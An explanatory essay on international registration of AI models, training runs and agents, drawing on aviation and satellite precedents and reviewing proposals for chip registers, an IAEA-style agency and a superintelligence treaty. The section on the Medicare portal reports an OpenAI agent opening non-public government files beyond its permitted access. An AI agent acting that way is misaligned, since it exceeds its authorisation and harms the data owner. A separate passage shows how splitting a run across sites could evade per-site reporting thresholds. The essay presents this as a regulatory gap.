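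The second principle causes most of the trouble. Suppose a French hospital sends patient records to an American satellite for analysis. Under Yaffe's rule, French and EU law would apply until the records left the ground station and again when the results came back, with only American law applying in between. But the GDPR regulates the processing itself, which happens in orbit. The United States could adopt Yaffe's principle for its own regulators, but it couldn't exempt a company with European customers from European law.

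The rule could also encourage the satellite equivalent of an open registry. A company that wanted light supervision could set up in a willing state and order its launches from there, since a state that procures a launch can register the satellite. Requiring a link to the launch gives some protection, but governments can interpret that link loosely, as they did with New Skies' satellites.

In shipping, port inspections partly make up for a negligent flag state. The nearest equivalent for computing centres in orbit would be a check at the ground station, where officials could block traffic but would see only encrypted data. If the satellites could relay data to one another, the operator could also send the data down to whichever country had the weakest checks.

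Yaffe's security test wouldn't help foreign regulators much. It would show that outsiders can't get into the hardware, which matters to a bank, but a registrar would also want to know what the model is doing. Sharma comes closer to meeting that need. He wants international law to require monitoring software, built into the satellite's hardware, that reports in real time whether the satellite complies with privacy laws on Earth. He doesn't explain who would write the software or which country's law it would apply. Governments would have to agree on both before launch, because changing the hardware afterwards would be very difficult.

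## Where the precedents fail for software

An aircraft is one object in one place, with a mark that an inspector can read. It lands at airports where officials can board it, changes little from year to year, usually has one operator at a time, and comes off the register when its owner scraps it. Ships mostly fit this description, and so do satellites, except that officials cannot board satellites. A computing cluster in one building also fits fairly well, but model weights, training runs and AI agents fit badly, in different ways.

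### One model, many copies

Unlike a company that sells a jet, a company that sends its model weights to a partner keeps an identical copy, and neither copy is more original than the other. The Chicago Convention's ban on registration in two states makes sense for an aircraft, but copies of one model in A and C could be on two registers without either entry being wrong.

A registrar can give a file of weights something like a serial number by calculating its hash, a short string that depends on every number in the file. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation and check the result against the register. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and developers change weights all the time. They fine-tune models (train them further for a particular purpose), quantise them (store the numbers less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware) and merge two models into one.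 A merged model has two parents, which might be registered in different countries. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a fine-tuned model produces harmful content, it is hard to say who is responsible without knowing the model's parentage.

One fix is to register the original model and require a new entry only after a substantial change. The EU's rule for modified models, which sets the threshold at a third of the original compute, works roughly this way. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Its developers then fine-tuned it to follow instructions and hold conversations, using 14.8 billion more tokens, about 1.3% of the original amount. Another company could have done this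 fine-tuning and stayed far below the threshold. Fine-tuning meant to remove a model's safeguards would presumably stay below it too.

Requiring an entry for every changed version would cover these cases, but it would make the important entries hard to find. Lidin and colleagues, for example, released several snapshots from the middle of training as well as the finished model and the fine-tuned one. Aviation offers little help in deciding when one model has become another, because an aircraft keeps its registration when it gets new engines.

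### Recognising a model without a tail number

Someone who downloads a model can rename the file, delete the documentation and present the model as their own. A registrar who suspected this would have to recognise the model itself. *SELF* (2025) divides the current methods into watermarks, which a developer adds on purpose, and fingerprints, which rely on features the model already has. Fingerprints have an advantage for models already in circulation because they don't require anyone to have marked the model beforehand.

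*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tests a method that gives a model specially constructed prompts and looks at the first token of each answer. Models derived from the same original tend to keep its preferences for certain first tokens. The tests covered 463 models that developers had trained further and 230 quantised ones, all based on five open models. The method recognised a high share of them, with a false positive rate close to zero. The derivatives it missed had often lost much of their general ability, which is encouraging because it suggests that disguising a model might also make it worse. But the developers of most of these derivatives presumably weren't trying to hide anything.

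False accusations are the more serious risk for a public register. *Stemma* (2026) uses 770 pairs of models, 98 related and 672 unrelated. It measures how many related pairs a method finds while wrongly matching at most 1% of the unrelated ones, since a false claim can have legal consequences. Even 1% would be high for a registrar, because comparing one suspect model with 1,000 unrelated entries would produce about ten false matches. The test also has too few unrelated pairs to establish a much lower rate, since 1% of 672 is only about seven. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models probably have.

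Some methods do worse than this. According to *SELF*, a leading earlier method, REEF, often flags independently trained models as copies. A dishonest accuser could also manipulate another method, HuRef, by choosing inputs that make two unrelated models look alike. If B claimed that A had kept the joint model after leaving the project, a registrar using such a method would have to choose the inputs itself. *SELF* proposes a method that needs no inputs because it compares the weights directly, but the registrar would need a copy of A's weights, which A might refuse to provide.

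In hardware attestation, a chip with a built-in secret key signs a record of the weights it has loaded, and the registrar checks the signature. The registrar doesn't have to infer anything from the model's behaviour, but the method works only on chips with this feature, and only if whoever runs the model has a reason to hand over the record. It is hard to find public error rates for attestation or watermarks that are comparable to the fingerprint results.

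### Training in several countries at once

In conventional training, all the chips compare results after every step, so developers have usually put them in one place. A method called DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) reduces this communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps, then sends out only the overall change in its weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes tests with up to 500 steps between these exchanges. The system averages the changes from all the sites, updates the shared model and sends it back for the next round.

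*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a training method in which sites don't have to wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others continue, and it catches up when it returns. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports a live test of this system across four regions of the United States. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, combine a similar method with splitting the model itself among groups of chips.

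| Source | Model size (parameters) | Where the training happened | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard | 12 billion | Four US regions, linked at 2 to 5 gigabits per second | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | Up to 9 billion | Eight separate groups of chips | Benchmark scores about equal to conventional training |
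| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Contributors on the internet, free to join or leave | 67.1% on a broad knowledge test, against about 65.5% for two centrally trained models of similar size |
| Qi and colleagues | 107 billion | A network running at 1 gigabit per second | "Negligible" loss in training progress |

Lidin and colleagues compared their model with two centrally trained models, one of which Meta released in 2023, so their result shows that the method works but not that it matches current models. Their model also scored lower than both on some other tests.

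The sources disagree somewhat about how much efficiency is lost. In one of Google's comparisons, the average benchmark score was 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. But Epoch AI, relying on an earlier study of DiLoCo, estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. Both could be right, since benchmarks can miss a small loss in quality and Google has improved the method. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods do relatively better as models get larger, which favours Google's more optimistic view. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cautions that most of the research had measured how well a model predicts text, and that much less was known about performance after fine-tuning. Google's team says its version causes no problems at that stage.

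Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised runs, and it didn't expect them to catch up this decade. Training the 72-billion-parameter model took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is a twentieth of the EU's notification threshold.

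A consortium of governments would have a better option, because it could afford dedicated fibre-optic cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, connected by a network 4,800 kilometres long. The run would take at most 5% longer than it would at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The sites would still compare results after every step, as in conventional training, so the design avoids DiLoCo's possible loss of quality. Nvidia has tested a similar arrangement with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, farther than Paris is from Berlin.

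Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can find enough power. Governments might split a training run across sites earlier for political reasons, for instance because each wants some of the chips in its own territory.

They would also each get a copy of the model. In DiLoCo, every site has a full set of weights throughout the run, so a partner that left halfway could continue training alone. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, has instead split an 8-billion-parameter model among its participants, so each needs to hold only part of it. This would suit partners who didn't fully trust one another, but nobody has shown that it works for a frontier model.

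### A run that no single site has to report

Suppose A, B and C drop the plan for one cluster in A and each host a site instead. They divide a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations equally, so each site does 4 × 10²⁵. If the law applies a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations to each site, none has to report. If it applies the threshold to the whole run, the project is 20% over and must report.

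A run split equally among *n* sites can reach almost *n* times the threshold before any site has to report, so 23 sites could train a model with nearly 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Lowering the site threshold to 10²⁵ would make all three sites in the example report, but the partners could avoid this by using 13 sites. The lower threshold would also require reports on many smaller projects.

The EU and New York count the total computation used to train a model, so splitting a run across borders shouldn't avoid their thresholds. In practice, someone has to add up the shares. Inspectors in A could examine every record at their own site and correctly conclude that it had done 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but they would need figures from B and C to know the total. The total must also include earlier stages of training, since A could otherwise train a model up to 9 × 10²⁵ operations and pass it to C to finish.

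A rule based on cluster size wouldn't solve this. If the run took 100 days and used 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, as Epoch AI assumes for its own example, the three sites would together need a maximum speed of about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That is less than half the limit in the former American reporting rule for clusters, so a registrar would have received no report even if it had treated the three sites as one cluster.

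It is also unclear whether distant data centres that train a model together count as one cluster. Epoch AI's database of computing clusters counts chips as one cluster only if they are on a continuous campus without significant physical separation. But Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt training run describes data centres thousands of kilometres apart as "a single cluster". Each definition suits its purpose, because the database records buildings and the plan is about training.

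The Commerce Department's 2024 test, which treats machines as one cluster if their connection is faster than 300 gigabits per second, gives odd results with newer training methods. Epoch AI's fibre network would easily pass it. The four American regions in Google's experiment would not, although they trained one model together. Whether sites legally counted as one cluster or several would depend on the training method, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

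Registering sites and runs separately would avoid most of this. The host state could register each site for inspection and power, and the partners could register the run under one number that all three sites had to quote. If the sites used Google's method, the syncer would have much of the necessary information, because each site sends it counts of steps taken and tokens processed. A registrar could estimate each site's share from those counts and the size of the model. The syncer's operator would be an obvious registrant for the run, even though the syncer runs on ordinary processors and could be in a country with no AI chips.

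This repair assumes that someone runs the syncer. The 72-billion-parameter model had no operator in the usual sense. Each contributor provided at least eight advanced Nvidia chips and put its updates in cloud storage. A validator, coordinated through a blockchain, scored the updates and chose which to use in each round, and every contributor applied the same changes. Anyone could join without approval. A company, Covenant AI, led the project and released the model, so a registrar could still hold it responsible for the release. But the company didn't control the contributors' machines, and if a similar group released a model anonymously, the registrar might have nobody to contact. Epoch AI concludes that such projects limit how far governments can regulate AI through large data centres.

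### No port of entry

Model weights don't pass through a port where officials could inspect them. At two bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 144 gigabytes. It could cross a border in about four minutes on a 5-gigabit-per-second connection. If the sender encrypted it, officials would have trouble distinguishing it from other traffic.

Governments can still check the data centre that trains a model and the company that sells access to it. Checks are also possible when AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, visit websites and use other people's services. Those services could ask for identification before they let an agent do anything important.

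### Identifiers and registers for agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* cites legal scholar Kolt's survey of proposals for agent identifiers. The simplest identifiers would show only that an AI agent was involved in an activity, which wouldn't tell a website's owner whom to complain to. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying each agent to a legal person and to the documents that define its authority. The owner could then find out who was responsible for the agent and what it was allowed to do.

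Most agent registries companies have built so far are designed to help software find and use agents. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five of them. Under Google's A2A protocol, an agent's operator posts a file on its own website with the agent's name, abilities and address, so the information is only as reliable as the operator. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a directory that a business manages for its own agents. The NANDA index is supposed to let others verify claims about an agent while protecting privacy.

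*Beyond DNS* (2025) explains who would vouch for agents under the NANDA system. A company could run its own registry and have its compliance staff issue the credentials. An industry could run a shared registry that relied on accredited bodies, or a public registry could leave the checks to automated protocols. The shared industry registry is most like joint registration of aircraft, but its members would be companies, which would not have the duties that states accept under a treaty.

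*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) argues that an agent's identity must be signed and versioned, and must include its life-cycle stage, such as whether it is still in service. Otherwise, others can't tell an approved agent from an imitation or an outdated copy. The signature would serve the same purpose as the painted mark on an aircraft, and the version number would keep track of frequent changes. If an operator ran a thousand copies of an agent at once, each copy would probably also need its own number so that investigators could find the right logs.

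These identifiers work only for agents that carry them. A website could turn away agents without one, but an agent using an ordinary web browser might look like a human visitor. Most visitors to a public website are anonymous, so a missing identifier doesn't stand out there the way an unmarked aircraft does at an airport.

### Taking a model off the register

Software registries have rules for publishing and retiring entries. *AgentHub* (2025) recommends the same for agent registries, so that a publisher could mark an agent as outdated or revoke its entry. Revoking an entry warns people not to use the agent, but it doesn't remove the copies they already have.

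Removal from the register can mean that an aircraft no longer exists. A registrar could almost never confirm that released model weights no longer exist. Covenant AI released its model under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it, so other people could keep running the model indefinitely even if the company deleted its own files.

The registrar could instead keep the entry permanently, mark the model as withdrawn and require the registrant to maintain a contact. A launching state is likewise permanently liable for its satellite. But states rarely disappear, while a joint venture set up to train one model could close a year after releasing it. A, B and C would have to agree beforehand on who would be responsible for the model after the venture closed, and they would have little reason to volunteer.

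### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what a contact state could and couldn't do. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a company spokesperson said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

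The delay became a larger issue than the files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) covers the public announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
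| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 97 |

If the United States had been the registered contact state for this agent, and Australia had named an office to receive US warnings, this would probably have changed nothing for the first 54 days, because nobody had noticed the incident and there was no warning to pass on. OpenAI says it learned of the incident only in August, during a review of past agent activity, and the Australian government's own systems had not detected it either.

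For the next 29 days, OpenAI had a record of the incident but didn't tell Australia. A contact state would have helped only if OpenAI had been required to report to it by a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the decision to notify was up to them, Reuters reports in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Lack of contact with the company was not the problem, since Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

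A contact state would most clearly have shortened the last nine days. OpenAI had written to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news did not reach the prime minister's office until 19 September. A warning from one government to a staffed office in another would probably have arrived within a day or so. A contact state could have cut at most 38 of the 92 days, and only nine of them without a new duty for the company to report.

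If Australian staff had noticed the agent in June, a contact state might have been more useful, because they could have asked that state who was responsible. But they would have had to identify the agent first. It was an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, so a register of models on the market might not have included it. A useful register would have to cover agents that developers test on the open internet, even if they never sell them.

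With a joint system, the delay could easily have been longer. If A owned the agent, B operated it and C had trained its model, each might have assumed that another would tell Australia. Under ICAO's 1967 resolution, one state answers complaints. A rule like that wouldn't have been enough, because Australia needed a warning before it knew it had anything to complain about. A similar rule for AI would also have to make the chosen state responsible for sending warnings.

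In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. They include compulsory reporting by a deadline, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. The government hadn't decided how long the deadline would be, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Australia could then enforce the deadline against OpenAI directly, because the company does business there. It would need a contact state more for an agent whose developer has no customers, staff or property in Australia.

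## Proposals for a joint or international AI register, 2023 to 2026

Because AI projects can cause harm in countries that have no authority over the developer, researchers have proposed several international registers. Some would list chips and others training runs. Under one proposal, an international body would certify governments, which would keep the lists themselves. The researchers mainly want to prevent dangerous AI projects, so most of them treat the paperwork of a consortium like the one formed by A, B and C as secondary.

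### Chips and their owners

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty lets its members export nuclear material only to countries that comply with IAEA safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, a country could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if it regulated AI to an agreed standard.

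The United States and its allies would start with a register of chip transfers like the one Sastry and colleagues discuss. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The register would cover a tiny part of the chip market. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips.

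If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible for it, so every company in the chain would have a reason to check its buyers. Auditors would also visit a random sample of factories, sellers and data centres. A large training run needs so many chips that these random checks would probably reveal a diversion, so auditors wouldn't have to count every chip. Later chips could help confirm their own location. A server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply, which takes longer from farther away.

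Belfield also describes chips that would suit a joint project because they would begin a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic signature. A, B and C would then each have a veto, even though the machines were in A and a company from C operated them. This wouldn't let C stop a run already under way. For that, the partners could use chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed certificate, but they would first have to agree on who issued the certificates.

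A proposed non-profit called OHGOOD, short for the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, would keep a chip register outside any government and publish it by default. It would record rentals as well as sales, because AI companies rent many of their chips. The buyer would have to confirm each sale, so that a seller could not report a false sale and keep the chip. Buyers in countries with lax registration laws would face extra checks.

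Under OHGOOD, a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price would encourage honest filing. The chip's owner would get it back in yearly instalments over five years. At $40,000 a chip, the deposit on a cluster of 100,000 chips would be $200 million, a much stronger incentive than New York's penalty of $1,000 a day. The scheme would need the cooperation of only a few chip makers, although their governments might have to compel them.

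For the joint project, OHGOOD would list B's company as the owner and C's company as the renter. It would leave precise locations for a later stage, so at first A might not learn from the register that the chips were in its territory.

### Training runs under an agency like the IAEA

A chip register shows who could train a powerful model, but not whether they are doing so. Belfield would leave that to national regulators. A company would notify its government before starting a training run above a set threshold, around 10²⁶ operations when he wrote. An International AI Agency would set common standards for the regulators and check that countries followed them. The IAEA has a similar role at Urenco's German and Dutch plants, where Euratom keeps the accounts and the IAEA verifies them.

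The agency's first checks would be simple, such as comparing a company's published safety policy with what independent testers found. Later it might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The test wouldn't reveal the content of the work. This would protect trade secrets, but the agency would need the operator's own records to tell an undeclared run from an ordinary job.

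Inspections would come last, and Belfield expects them to take a long time to arrange, since the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. The American pharmaceutical industry also lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect its trade secrets. He would therefore limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors might only check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment on a few racks.

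Critics of the comparison with the IAEA say that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that training is physical even if the finished model isn't. He estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, with tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. But he concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training improved, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 suggest that it has.

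Belfield also presented his plan as an extension of duties that companies already had. One was the American requirement to report large clusters and training runs, which ended in January 2025. The United States would have to restore it before an agency could check compliance.

### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modelled partly on ICAO, because ICAO sets standards and leaves licensing to governments. The organization would certify countries after examining their AI laws and their ability to enforce them.

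National regulators would do the licensing. In one version of the plan, they would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, companies that use large amounts of compute for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for the chips they bought and report customers who trained frontier models. The international organisation could keep its own record of where AI chips were and who owned them.

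Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, while keeping their own power to punish those companies. This would have appealed to the members of Air Afrique, some of which reportedly lacked the staff to run a full aircraft register.

Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Certified countries could also refuse to export chips to uncertified ones. Governments are usually reluctant to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave it to the others. Under this plan the bans would already be in national law, so countries would have to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. The plan's weakness is that a country with a large market could leave and lead others to do the same.

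Import bans are also harder to apply to software, which doesn't pass through a port of entry. Trager and colleagues recognise this and say trade controls would have to evolve.

If A were uncertified, the joint project might be unable to import chips or sell its service in D, even if B and C had excellent regulators, so the partners would have a strong reason to choose a certified host. But certification wouldn't settle which of them registered the model. A's regulator would license the data centre, and A and C could both claim authority over the training.

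### A treaty that would forbid the joint model

The strictest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The treaty would halt, possibly for decades, progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The institute expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods.

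Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move the chips into declared facilities. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The state would give an international technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and would update it at least every 90 days. Transfers would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until the body certified its destruction. This method of deregistration would not work for model weights.

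The draft's definition of a cluster can include chips at separate sites, an issue that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left open. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or "are networked to perform workloads together". The last test would cover the chips that Google used to train one model across four American regions connected by slower links. But if the sites were in different countries, each government would still file for the chips in its own jurisdiction.

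A state would also have to report any training run above 10²² operations before it began, and give access to the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present and give written approval. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one, so a cluster small enough to stay off the register couldn't easily train a forbidden model.

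A joint model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be at 200 times the legal limit. For a smaller model, A would have to register the cluster under the draft because the cluster is on its territory, but both A and C might have to report the training.

Inspectors would check the facilities by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some declared jobs to see whether the results matched. Members would generally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take other measures to disrupt the project. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. A, B and C could be in the treaty and still have little say in how its rules were applied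 to them.

### One consortium that owns the system

Governments could also build the most advanced AI together, which would leave only one project to register. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level across all kinds of mental work, through an organisation modelled on Intelsat. Several countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought prefers it to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and CERN, because it expects AGI to have mainly commercial uses, as Intelsat's satellites did.

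*My favourite version of an international AGI project* (MacAskill, 2026) sketches how such a project might work, though MacAskill calls the note closer to work in progress than a normal publication. According to another copy of the note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project. Votes would depend on each country's investment, with 52% for the United States, and the members would distribute control over the compute and the model weights.

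The consortium would be the obvious registrant because it would own the system and presumably have its own legal personality. It could also keep the register, as ESA does for its satellites. But ESA has no monopoly on satellites, and other governments can track what it launches. A consortium with a monopoly on AGI would be checking its own work unless outsiders could inspect it. The United States would also have enough voting shares to win any vote that needed only a simple majority, which would make the problem worse.

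Nobody outside the project would be allowed to train a frontier model. The members could enforce this ban on their own companies but would have to persuade other countries to accept it, for instance by offering them some of the benefits. Intelsat is a poor guide to registration because it isn't among the four organisations that had accepted the right to register satellites by 2023.

### Trade secrets and missing chips

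Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to a company's own government, and a major reason is that an inspector who learns enough to check a training run may also learn how to copy it. The international organisation they propose would still need some technical knowledge to write good standards, and they suggest learning from the IAEA. After secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from its members, but only a few staff could see it, and they had to sign non-disclosure agreements. A government could also recommend an AI standard without giving the technical reasons, although others might then be harder to convince.

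Scher and colleagues accept much more exposure. Their inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices out of the building, and the system would log what they read, but inspectors could still remember a useful training method. C's company would have to show its work to American and Chinese officials, whose governments might be its main rivals. Scher and colleagues admit that leaks are one of the plan's risks but consider the risk from superintelligence far greater.

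Smuggling is a problem for any register of chips, and refusing to sell to some countries makes it more profitable. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and insignificant, but demand has grown for two years since then. Monitoring chips from the factory onwards, as Scher and colleagues propose, would make new chips harder to divert but would not affect those already sold.

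Belfield isn't very worried about old chips. He argues that they become outdated within a few years or even months, so a company cut off from new ones would soon fall behind its competitors. Scher and colleagues answer this kind of argument by saying that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a hidden cluster could train a model that would once have needed 27 times as much compute.

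Both arguments make sense, because old chips matter less to a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals than to one that wants to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger. The second aim requires searching for existing chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 is well below that. For small clusters they rely on sales records, whistleblowers and police investigations, which depend on a government that wants to find the chips.

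The same improvement in methods would gradually make any compute threshold too high. Scher and colleagues would respond by banning some AI research and, if necessary, lowering the thresholds. They acknowledge that such a ban is controversial, and it goes far beyond what most people would expect from a register.

### Would governments join, and who would pay?

Prominent figures, including the UN Secretary-General and the Pope, supported the idea of an international AI agency in 2023, but Belfield notes that there was no substantive plan for one at that time. In 2024, governments including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes and agreed to cooperate on testing. Belfield hoped that this cooperation would grow into an agency. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty did not yet exist.

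The proposals deal with reluctant great powers in different ways. Belfield thinks the United States and its allies would probably have to start without China, partly because of American fears of espionage and Chinese anger over chip export controls. Trager and colleagues also allow for starting with a small group. Scher and colleagues don't think that would be enough, because they estimate that the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They propose starting with measures such as sharing information and adding stricter ones later.

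China's absence would matter less if the register only had to show who was responsible for a joint project. If countries A, B and C were allies, they could identify their cluster and name a contact without China's agreement. They would need China to take part only if they also wanted assurance that China wasn't secretly training something more powerful.

The American export rules of 2026 already perform some of the functions of a chip register, but they can't reassure a country that distrusts the United States.

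The proposals' costs vary widely. Keeping a list of transfers from six large companies would be fairly cheap, since they presumably track their own chips already. Trager and colleagues expect small countries to save money by sharing inspectors. The draft treaty would cost far more, because governments would have to pay for inspectors and might have to build new facilities for chips from smaller sites, while companies would give up the profits from more capable models. Chips with reliable built-in monitoring could reduce the number of inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

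### The 1967 aircraft criteria, rewritten for A, B and C

None of these proposals specifies how three governments should share one entry. ICAO's 1967 terms for joint aircraft registers do, and can be adapted to the joint AI model. The adaptation below is a thought experiment, not a published proposal. It assumes that C keeps the main entry because its company runs the training.

| 1967 criterion | Version for the joint AI project | What it would need |
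|---|---|---|
| Members are jointly responsible | A, B and C each answer for the cluster, the training run and the released weights, whichever of them caused the problem | A treaty that lists their duties |
| One state handles complaints | C answers complaints for all three and warns affected countries of an incident by a fixed deadline | An agreement among the partners, and laws that make their companies report to C |
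| Aircraft carry a common mark | The entries for the chips, the training run and each released version of the model all quote one project number | An agreement among the partners |
| Members apply uniform rules | All three countries use the same reporting thresholds, safety tests and security standards | An agreement among the partners, and matching national laws |
| Every member is in the Chicago Convention | Every partner is in the same AI treaty, and a partner that leaves still answers for models trained while it was a member | A treaty |

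The clause on a common number would be the easiest to adopt. Countries A, B and C could print the number on their existing forms, and officials in D could use it to trace a chatbot to a data centre in A. It would identify only labelled copies, so identifying a stolen copy of the weights would still depend on imperfect methods for recognising models.

The partners could also name C as the contact state without anyone else's permission, but they would have to publish the choice so that D knew whom to contact. The deadline for warnings isn't in the 1967 terms, but the Medicare incident showed the need for one.

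Joint responsibility is harder to apply to AI. The Chicago Convention already listed the duties of a state of registry, so in 1967 the Council only had to say that the members shared them. AI has no equivalent list that applies worldwide. The partners would have to decide, for instance, whether they owed D a safe model, a secure copy of the weights or only an honest answer about who trained it. They could promise these things to D in their own agreement, but D would have no sure way to enforce the promise unless they also accepted the jurisdiction of a court or arbitrator.

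They also couldn't make D accept the joint entry in place of its own. The 1967 resolution could bind every ICAO member because, as Goreish describes it, it interpreted a treaty they had all joined. No AI treaty gives an international body that power over D, so D could still require the provider to file with its own regulator as well as registering jointly.

The last criterion raises the same difficulty, because the partners have no treaty to belong to. Certification under Trager and colleagues' plan could serve instead, since it would show that all three governments met a common standard. Scher and colleagues' draft couldn't, at least for a model of this size, because it would forbid the project the partners wanted to register.

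The next table compares this arrangement with registration by only one of the partners.

| Question | A registers, as host | C registers, as the operator's state | All three register jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the cluster? | A | C, if A agrees | A, for all three |
| Who can get the training records? | A, if they are kept there | C | C, for all three |
| Does the entry cover training in other countries? | No, only A's part | Yes, if C's company runs all of it | Yes, if the partners host the sites |
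| Who answers to D? | A, mainly for the cluster | C, mainly for its company | C first, and all three if a treaty makes them liable |
| Can it start without a new treaty? | Yes | Yes | Only the number, the contact and the uniform rules |

The joint version is clearly better for D, which would have one office to contact and possibly three governments to hold responsible. It is less attractive to B. Under either of the simpler systems, B might only have to report what its company owned, but with joint responsibility it would answer for training it neither hosted nor supervised. Airlines' home governments faced a similar decision after 1967, and hardly any chose joint registration.

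A, B and C could avoid that problem by adopting the three clauses that need no treaty and leaving each government responsible for its own part. They would still need a rule for disagreements, which the 1967 resolution doesn't provide. They could let any partner stop a training run and require all three to agree before it restarts. With the certificate-controlled chips that Belfield describes, C could enforce a stop even if A refused to cut the power. The rule would protect D only until the model was released, because the partners couldn't use those chips to stop copies running on other people's machines.
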